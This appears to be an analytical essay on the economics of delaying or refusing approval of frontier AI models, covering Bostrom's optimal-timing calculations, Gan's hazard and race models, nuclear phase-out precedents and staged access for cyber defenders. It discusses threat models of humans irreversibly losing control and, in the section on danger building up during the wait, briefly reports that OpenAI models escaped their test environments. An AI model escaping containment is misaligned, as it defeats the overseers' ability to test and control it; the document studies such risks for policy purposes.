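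Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits if it is harmless and do $1 trillion of damage if it is not, and the chance of harm is 5 per cent. Approving it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or $45 billion. Waiting a year reduces the benefits by $20 billion. If research during that year is certain to show whether the model is harmful, the authority can approve it only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 80, or $76 billion. If the research shows nothing, the authority approves the model a year late, which is worth 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 1,000, or $26 billion. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of a clear answer is above 38 per cent.

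As in the earlier model of the Golden Rice decision, waiting has no option value if no answer will ever arrive. It also has none if the answer would not change the authority's decision, or if the authority could withdraw the product later without lasting harm, because it could then approve at once and learn from use. A developer can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so publishing them justifies a longer wait.

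The prospect of better knowledge can justify either more or less caution today. In 2000 the economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich pointed out that people who expect to understand a danger better later can also expect to handle it better, which is a reason to accept more of it now. Whether this reason outweighs the case for caution depends on people's attitude to risk. The argument for accepting more danger is weak if the harm would leave nobody able to respond.

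### A formula for the best delay

A delay can also reduce the danger itself, and a small model with illustrative numbers shows how long that makes it worth waiting. Let *r* now stand for the risk that releasing the AI today would kill everyone, rather than for the share of danger a gate removes. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate *g*, so after *t* years it is *r* × exp(−*gt*). For each year of waiting, a share *c* of people die because the release came later.

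At the start, the risk falls by *g* × *r* a year. If that is less than *c*, waiting costs more than it saves from the first day, and the best delay is zero. Otherwise the authority should wait until the yearly fall in risk has shrunk to *c*, which happens after

*t*\* = (1/*g*) × ln(*g* × *r* / *c*) years.

In the table, *c* is 0.75 per cent a year, roughly the share of the world's population that dies each year. This amounts to assuming that the release would end death, which strongly favours haste.

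| Risk today (*r*) | Rate of safety progress (*g*) | Fall in risk over one year | Best delay | Risk left at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 99% | 10 months | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 39% | 3.8 years | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 5% | none | 10% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | none | 1% |

When safety research progresses slowly, a delay isn't worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, because each year of waiting does more harm than that year's research prevents. When research progresses quickly, only a short delay is justified, because researchers soon remove the danger. Rates in between justify the longest delays, but at a 10 per cent risk no rate justifies waiting more than about 4.9 years.

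Nobody knows *g*, and a fixed delay based on a guess can go wrong. Suppose the authority orders a delay of 3.8 years because it believes *g* is 0.5. If it is right, the total loss from the remaining risk and from waiting falls from 10 to 4.3 per cent. If *g* is actually 0.05, the loss rises to 11.1 per cent. If *g* is 5, the loss is 2.8 per cent, but a ten-month delay would have cut it to 0.8 per cent. An authority that measured progress during the delay could avoid both mistakes.

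The answer also depends heavily on *c*. No current model would end death. At the earlier price of $10 million a life, delaying a single model that adds $155 billion a year to the US economy loses the equivalent of about 1 life in 22,000 each year. If *g* is 0.5, some delay is worthwhile when the risk of everyone in the country dying exceeds about 1 in 11,000. A delay of years would also hold back later models, so *c* would rise as the delay went on.

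### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a much fuller calculation of this kind for AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building such a system to risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers have. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. The patient might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not indefinitely. He argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

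His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so he would accept any risk below 97 per cent. The threshold is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If remaining life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

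Once waiting is possible, the acceptable risk falls. In the next model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year until the launch, and safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula gives these best waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
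| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The pattern matches the small model, but the assumed death rate overstates the early harm of waiting. A constant 2.5 per cent a year fits a life expectancy of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the population a year. With that lower rate, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year grows from 8 months to about 11 years. The lower rate overcorrects, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the size of the change shows that the exact waiting times are not very reliable.

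Other changes have smaller effects. Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year lengthens that 8-month wait to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. The best wait is also shorter if the quality of life after the launch is better, and longer if people are reluctant to gamble with their lives.

Bostrom's main practical conclusion is that, under his assumptions about safety progress, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years after superintelligence exists and before it is fully deployed. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He therefore assumes that safety research will advance very rapidly for some weeks or months, stay fast for about another year,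 and then slow as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development before that point to reach the productive period sooner.

Bostrom also models a developer who keeps testing a system without knowing how dangerous it is. Riskier systems fail more often, so the developer does best by launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after repeated failures, rather than fixing the delay in advance. This is his most useful result for an approval gate, but it depends on tests that distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones better than today's tests for loss of control do.

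### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could leave people worse off than no pause. Besides driving work to rivals who do not wait, it could fail in several ways:

- It comes too early. People decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when researchers could have learned more.
- Regulators demand paperwork that slows useful applications, and staff who could have reduced real dangers spend their time on compliance.
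- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends and people have had no chance to adapt to intermediate systems.
- An exemption for national security moves the work into military projects, where outsiders can see less of it.
- A temporary halt becomes permanent because, each time the end date arrives, the people in charge find a reason to put it off again.

Some kinds of pause carry fewer of these risks. A leading developer could voluntarily use part of its lead for safety work, and the pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. A government moratorium could last longer but would be harder to end. Bostrom thinks a rule that permits deployment once a system meets safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but he doubts that anyone could define the standards precisely enough. He gives no probabilities for any of these failures. They are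 reasons to design a pause carefully, but they cannot show that a well-designed pause would do more harm than good.

### Objections to counting only the living

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this restriction striking in someone whose earlier work stressed the vast number of people who may live in the far future. He also objects that the calculation measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. Many would refuse to gamble humanity's survival on a chance of living to 1,000. He notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and he would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

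Bostrom states openly that his paper considers only the interests of existing people, and he does not claim that it supports any particular policy. In reply to critics, he has said that he does not think these interests are all that matters, but that they are one part of a plausible moral view and worth analysing separately. He has also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving every possible future person. To the objection that people want to protect their children, he replies that they also love their parents, who have less time to wait, so the two concerns may roughly cancel out.

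That last reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Counting future generations as well lengthens the best delay. Adding Jones's single future generation triples the value at stake, which has the same effect in the formula as tripling *r*. With *g* at 0.5, the best delay then rises from 3.8 to 6 years for a 10 per cent risk, and from nothing to 1.4 years for a 1 per cent risk. If only humanity's survival counted, deaths during the wait would no longer matter, and *c* would be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, the best delay for the 10 per cent risk would be 7.8 years.

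The objection about consent is harder to answer by changing a number in the calculation. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the share of people who die at launch. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would be worthwhile under the calculation if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that exchange, even though average life expectancy would rise. His critics also point out that medical research might extend life without superintelligence, and that some failures could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait, and he models one, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

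### Danger that builds up during the wait

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient faces the risk only on the day of the operation. His timing models likewise put the risk of AI catastrophe at launch, but OpenAI's models escaped their test environments before release.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of danger. *State hazard* builds up the longer people run a model of a given capability, since each month gives it more chances to act against their intentions. *Step hazard* comes with each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing development spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A full pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from the existing model continues to build up.

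A month's pause lowers the total danger if

(share of later hazard that a month's research removes) × (hazard still to come) > (hazard of the current model during that month).

Gan uses *safety productivity* to mean how much protection a month of research provides. If it is zero, the left side is zero and a pause only adds exposure, unless developers later pass through the more dangerous stages faster.

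Gan puts numbers on this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, it lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Gan chose the safety productivity so that an early 12-month pause would cut this chance to 40 per cent, the figure the AI Futures Project gives for a system of independent risk assessments. At that productivity, each month of research at its usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

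In this scenario an early pause works best. The later a month's pause comes, the less it reduces danger, as the models become more dangerous to keep running, and after about month 16 it increases danger. Bostrom's late pause rests on different assumptions. Gan finds it best to delay the pause to about month 9 if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The rise in productivity alone does not change the best date. Even with both changes, choosing the better date lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 per cent.

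The disagreement is about whether people can contain the finished system while they study it. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the final model is so dangerous that a month at that level of hazard would carry a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's pause makes sense if researchers can study the system safely. An authority that plans to hold a finished model for months therefore needs evidence about whether the model can be contained before the wait begins.

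### Promising both safety and a deadline

Regulators may want to promise both to cap monthly risk and to limit how long any advance is delayed. Gan asks when they can keep both promises. In the scenario, the cap is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and the longest delay allowed is 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

Arithmetic can show, before anyone chooses a policy, that the hazard ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay can't both be met. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it 5.8 times. If every chip is used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the permitted delay adds 12, so 30 months are available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive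 as in the scenario, 30 months is too short and no rule can meet both limits.

Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is at least 0.69 of the scenario's value. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much and can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the rest for more safety research. A cheaper version has a shorter first stage and leaves some computing power for customers.

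| Policy | Safety productivity (scenario = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then some computing power for customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 per cent loss understates how hard the first policy would be to live with. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and the loss looks modest only because the five-year total includes the very valuable services that follow. Comparing the two policies that leave an 8 per cent risk also shows the value of better knowledge. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the scenario's value could choose the policy that loses less than a third as much as the other.

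The 75 and 40 per cent risks, the 18 months and the 12 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the safety productivity follows from them. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of losing control. Gan also assumes that companies obey, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the hazard ends once AI surpasses the experts. For the model to hold, lessons from early research must also protect later models. If half of that knowledge were lost, the first policy would need safety research to be more productive than it is in the scenario. The model is most useful for showing which facts a regulator would need before making such a promise.

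A delay is also only one way to get more safety research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers taking the computing power for this research from customers while development continues on schedule. If customers gave up 11.5 per cent of the value of their services during the 18 months, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk were lower. The estimates rest on the same kind of judgement, but a fair test of any delay would compare it with this alternative as well as with doing nothing.

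### Speed limits and gradual adoption

A regulator can allow a limited release instead of either holding a model back or releasing it to everyone. People discover some dangers only by using a technology more widely, while other dangers become clear with time even if use does not grow. Wider use may cause irreversible harm, but waiting postpones the benefits.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who faces both kinds of learning while overseeing a company that knows more than the regulator. The company cares too little about harm to others, or gains too much from success, so it tends to expand too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap.

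The proof depends on how the company uses its private knowledge. If it goes more slowly than the cap allows, it must see some value in waiting for possible bad news. A company that is more willing than society to take risks would wait only when waiting is also good for society. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the company from going too fast. Among the rules that give this guarantee, an adaptive cap is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The regulator might have reason to abandon a fixed delay announced in advance, because new evidence may show that it is too long or too short.

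This supports permits that expand in stages, for example from vetted users to paying customers to the public. Each stage should be small enough to limit irreversible harm and large enough to produce useful evidence. The theorem does not determine how large that is. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of use and enforce limits on it, which is easier for sales than for a developer's internal use.

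Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a related conclusion in 2024. They found that when society learns about a technology's risks over time, it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as people become more confident. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage. The economist Joshua Gans found that the case for faster adoption is generally stronger when people learn from adoption itself. His result fits a medical chatbot, since wider use is a reasonable way to discover its common errors. Acemoglu and Lensman's result fits a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because wider use is a poor way to find out whether it can.

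### A fixed wait or a fixed risk

Two proposals from 2026 take opposite approaches to uncertainty about how much safety researchers will achieve during a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The length of the wait is fixed, so the remaining risk depends on how much researchers achieve in that time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addresses when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a certain capability. One of its options, as Gan reports it, is to cap the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 per cent a month as judged by outside assessors, and let the delay last as long as necessary to stay under the cap.

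The wait is the easier rule to enforce, because an inspector can count days. It applies to internal use, so it covers some dangers that a release gate misses, and it would not by itself keep the model from customers. At Gan's assumed productivity, 90 days of ordinary safety research would remove about 23 per cent of later hazard, or 43 per cent if the developer moved its capability researchers' computing power to safety. If safety research achieved nothing, the wait would delay the developer without making people safer.

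How well a delay of 60 to 90 days suits the danger depends on what researchers do with the time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in four days, so 60 days is ample for such a test and leaves time to fix problems. But even 90 days may be far too short to learn whether a model would resist human control. In the small model, with *c* at 0.75 per cent, 90 days is the best delay for a risk of about 1.7 per cent if *g* is 0.5, or about 0.5 per cent if *g* is 5. For a risk of 10 per cent, 90 days is too short at either value of *g*.

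The cap responds to danger directly, but 1 per cent a month is a loose limit. Three companies that each stayed at the cap for a year would together create about a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, the slightly looser ceiling would permit a 77 per cent chance over 30 months, though the policies that meet it result in a much lower chance. The cap could also cause very long delays. One way of enforcing the ceiling in that scenario delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Enforcing the cap also requires an assessor who can tell a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 5 per cent.

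The AI Futures Project has also proposed a much longer delay of superintelligence, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That is ten years if it would otherwise arrive in 2030. In the small model, with *c* at 0.75 per cent, a ten-year delay can be worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 20 per cent, and then only at certain rates of safety progress. Someone could therefore consistently support the proposal if they accept the 75 per cent risk in Gan's scenario or give enough weight to future generations, but not if they put the risk at 5 per cent and count only the living.

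The law might set an initial wait of 90 days and let the authority extend it by a month at a time. For each extension, the authority would have to name a test or repair under way that could change its decision, and estimate the chance that the work will finish in time. For the $100 billion model in the example, that chance would have to be above 38 per cent to justify a further year.

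## Counting the dangers that refusal creates

When a catastrophe would do thousands of times as much harm as a delay, even weak evidence of danger seems to justify refusing a model, provided the only harms of refusal are lost money, lost time and the deaths that faster progress would have prevented. This no longer holds if a refusal could also lead to a catastrophe, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Approval and refusal then both risk enormous losses, and raising *L* no longer favours caution.

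### Where these losses enter the comparison

Let *q* be the chance that refusing a model leads to a catastrophe that approving it would have prevented, and suppose that this catastrophe also does harm *L*. As before, *p* is the probability that the model is harmful and *B* is the benefit people lose if the authority refuses a harmless one. Approval has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusal now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B* + *qL*. Refusal is cheaper when

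*p* > (*B* + *qL*) / (*B* + *L*).

If *q* is zero, this rule is the same as the earlier one. As *L* grows, the earlier threshold falls towards zero, but this one never falls below *q*. However large the harm, the authority should refuse a model only if the model is more likely to cause it than the refusal is. The extra loss applies to correct refusals as well as false ones, because a rival can take the lead whether or not the refused model was dangerous.

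In the earlier example with a *d′* of 2 and false approvals 1,000 times as bad as false refusals, the best gate refused about 56 per cent of harmless models and caught 98 per cent of harmful ones. If every refusal also carried a 1 per cent chance of an equally large catastrophe, the best gate would refuse about 15 per cent of harmless models and catch 83 per cent of harmful ones. With a worthless test, this added risk would change the best policy from refusing everything to approving everything.

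Anyone who opposes a gate can claim that *q* is large, so the claim needs as much evidence as a claim about *p*.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Economists have estimated the harm done by caution about nuclear power, where the hazard is real. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning method to estimate the effects of the closures. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020),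 estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from 1,100 additional deaths.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its reactors and utilities burned fossil fuels instead, which raised the price of electricity. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. A 2019 version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. A 2020 summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts the accident's toll at an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation. If the study's estimates held for the whole country, deaths from higher prices would have passed that total within four years.

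On deaths alone, and using the earlier German figure, the closures would have been worthwhile only if they had prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 15 months. That comparison leaves out abandoned land and cleanup costs. Even so, Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers could have thought the closures worthwhile only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident.

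Both studies compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The German death toll is estimated from pollution, and the gap between the two versions shows how much such estimates can vary. The Japanese result depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster, and the national total is an extrapolation. The harm also came from what replaced the reactors, so a country that had replaced them with cheap, clean power would have avoided most of it.

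Losses of this size would seldom change a decision about extinction risk. At $10 million a life, 1,100 deaths amount to a loss of $11 billion, and a delay that costs this much is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone in the United States dying by about 1 in 310,000. Such deaths belong in *C*, the ordinary cost of delay. Refusing approval is more dangerous than granting it only if the refusal makes a catastrophe more likely, and critics of AI gates describe several ways it might.

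### A less careful rival

The most common argument is that if the United States holds its developers back, China will take the lead and build the dangerous systems with less care. Most estimates from 2026 put the American lead at several months. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months and that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

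Some measures suggest a smaller gap. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 per cent. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). But it was much weaker at hacking, reaching step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An authority worried about cyberattacks should therefore look at the lead in hacking rather than a general ranking.

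A delay to release need not use up any of this lead, because the developer can keep training new models while it waits. A halt to development would use some of it, though perhaps less than it seems. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying gets slower as the gap closes, because less is left to copy. If the follower's own research advances at a constant rate, and *u* is the ratio of progress from copying to progress from research when the leader halts, then

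time to catch up / lead in months = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

With *u* at 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. But the AI Futures Project chose the 12 months by judgement, and Gan worked backwards from it to find how much the follower must be copying. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone would catch up in six months.

In Gan's scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries develop at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, and to 27 per cent if both countries pause. On these numbers, a one-year pause by the leader alone reduces the risk nearly as much as a joint one. If the rival keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk or a rule that developers use only older models for research lowers the leader's own risk but raises the world's. Both rules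 slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. These figures depend on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends once one of them completes its most advanced system. If the follower's danger continues instead, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause by both countries is 79 per cent rather than 7 per cent.

### How rivals respond to restraint

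Whether rivals speed up or slow down matters as much as the size of the lead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. When more firms compete, each devotes more to speed, which raises the danger. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

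In this model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too, the opposite of what critics of a gate fear. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a weaker effect. When one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the others slow only part of the way, and with a different prize for winning they might not slow down at all. A rule that binds all three does far more, lengthening the most dangerous period of development from 18 to 69 months and cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 per cent. A national gate can bind every domestic developer but not foreign ones. If domestic developers kept to that slow pace, the foreign follower in Gan's other model would overtake them after about 14 months.

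In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two rivals would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each chooses how fast to advance, and both risk a shared disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, they race. If it is moderate, either racing or mutual restraint can last. If it is high, restraint is stable but constant racing is not. Fudenberg and Koh think the result might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, the argument that refusing approval lets a rival pull ahead is weakest where the danger is greatest, provided both governments believe in the danger and can see what the other is doing. Restraint is harder to sustain when each side can hide its strongest models for a time.

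There is still little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. An approval requirement that made a careful developer lose its lead might therefore also make it less careful. But the participants were playing a game, and the result may not hold for companies or governments, which have to answer to engineers, lawyers and voters.

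Even a secure lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. In Gan's scenario with a racing rival, the chance of a global catastrophe is 57 per cent if the leader puts 2.5 per cent of its computing power into making models more capable and 5 per cent into safety research. If it puts 5 per cent into capability and 25 per cent into safety, it advances faster and the chance still falls to 41 per cent. A developer that argues for approval because a rival is close behind should therefore have to show what it will do with the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and might not give the winner a decisive advantage.

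### Agreements and limits on chips

Governments can also reduce *q* by changing what the rival does. An agreement to pause together would remove the fear of falling behind if each side could catch the other cheating in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side does not respond. If a country is caught cheating in time, both race and its payoff falls to 1.0. Cheating therefore offers no expected gain once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

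That chance gets harder to maintain because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Catching up would take 12 months for a programme started at the beginning of the pause but only 5.7 months for one started two years later, and inspectors have to work more intensively to catch it. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving their cost extends the agreement to about 32 months. Without that saving, the agreement lasts about 25 months if both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it. No agreement is possible from the start if inspections cost twice as much, or if the rival has as much computing power as the leader and inspections don't become cheaper.

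Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact months mean little. Gan's more general finding is that a treaty needs inspection that improves over time and a believable threat to restart development if the other side cheats. If racing carried an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to stay paused, so the threat would not deter anyone. With payoffs based on that risk, an agreement could hold only between about month 6 and month 10 of a pause.

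Limits on chip exports slow the rival without its consent. Gan estimates how much different measures would help a leader that pauses as long as it can without losing the lead.

| Measure against the follower | Time to catch a halted leader (months) | Chance of global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 | 24% |
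| Copying from the leader halved | 14.9 | 18% |

The middle two rows represent limits on hardware, and the last represents better protection of the leader's methods. Copying matters most because it accounts for 81 per cent of the initial progress of Gan's follower. Anthropic made a similar claim about real companies in July 2026, when it called for tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, or training a model on another model's answers (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the controls. But if the claim is right, delaying a release could also slow the rival, because it cannot distil a model it cannot access.

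### Defenders without tools

A model that can find flaws in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any test of safety should count the benefits that waiting would delay, including better cybersecurity for hospitals. Its example is beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after Europe had them, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. This example includes lives lost to delay but no risk that approval would cause a catastrophe, so it cannot show that requiring approval for frontier models would do more harm than good.

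The warning about defence is stronger because attackers will soon have similar tools. In July, Kimi K3 completed AISI's easier simulated network once in ten attempts, three months after any model had first done so. The best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days. Import AI (2026) reports AISI's warning that defenders had little time before today's strongest hacking abilities might become available without the same safeguards.

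Delaying access for everyone wastes part of that window, and giving defenders early access avoids this. The table is based on the assumptions that attackers can get past a publicly released model's safeguards and that an openly published model of equal ability appears four months after the original is ready.

| Decision | Defenders get the ability | Attackers get the ability | Defenders' head start |
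|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | At once | At once | None |
| Delay for everyone by three months | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |
| Defenders at once, the public after three months | At once | Month 3 | 3 months |
| Refusal for everyone | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| Refusal for everyone except defenders | At once | Month 4 | 4 months |

Even *Out of Control*, which opposes premarket approval, considers early access for defenders reasonable. The value of early access depends on how many serious flaws defenders find and how many of those the software's owners fix before attackers can find them. An authority could require early users to report both numbers, then adjust the delay before public release accordingly.

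Staged access has weaknesses. Small firms and local hospitals without security staff may not qualify, although they run some of the least protected systems. A vetted user might leak access or misuse it, and a thief who copied the weights would immediately end the defenders' head start. These are reasons to limit the number of early users and monitor them, but withholding the model from all defenders would prevent only the leaks and misuse by vetted users.

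### Users who switch to less guarded models

If regulators refuse to approve a model, customers may choose another with weaker safeguards. The alternatives are good and often cheap. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text and cost 40 per cent less.

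Chinese open-weight models have weaker safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking when British and American evaluators asked it to. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, also helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

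These findings show that less guarded substitutes exist, but not how many people would switch to them because of a refusal. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards can download one whether or not the authority approves a guarded one. Refusal therefore adds to the danger mainly through other people, such as a company that gives a poorly guarded agent access to its systems, or customers whose money helps a careless developer grow.

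The risk that customers will switch to open-weight models also depends on the length of the delay, so it is a weak objection to a short delay and a much stronger one to a long delay or a ban. While a new model waits for approval, customers can keep using its predecessor, with the predecessor's safeguards. If open-weight models are four months behind, a 90-day delay ends before they match the model held back, so few customers would gain much by switching. During a one-year delay, customers would have access to an equally capable open-weight model for about eight months.

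### Comparing two likely futures

An authority should estimate the chance of catastrophe if it approves the model, *P*(approve), and the chance if it refuses, *P*(refuse), and then refuse only if

[*P*(approve) − *P*(refuse)] × *L* > *C*.

*P*(refuse) includes the risk from whatever other people are likely to do after the refusal. In the earlier illustration, a gate removed 21 per cent of a 2 per cent risk, or 0.42 percentage points. If the refusal adds 0.1 points of risk from a rival and unrepaired software, the gate still reduces the risk by 0.32 points. If it adds 0.5 points, the gate makes a catastrophe more likely, and no value of *L* can justify it.

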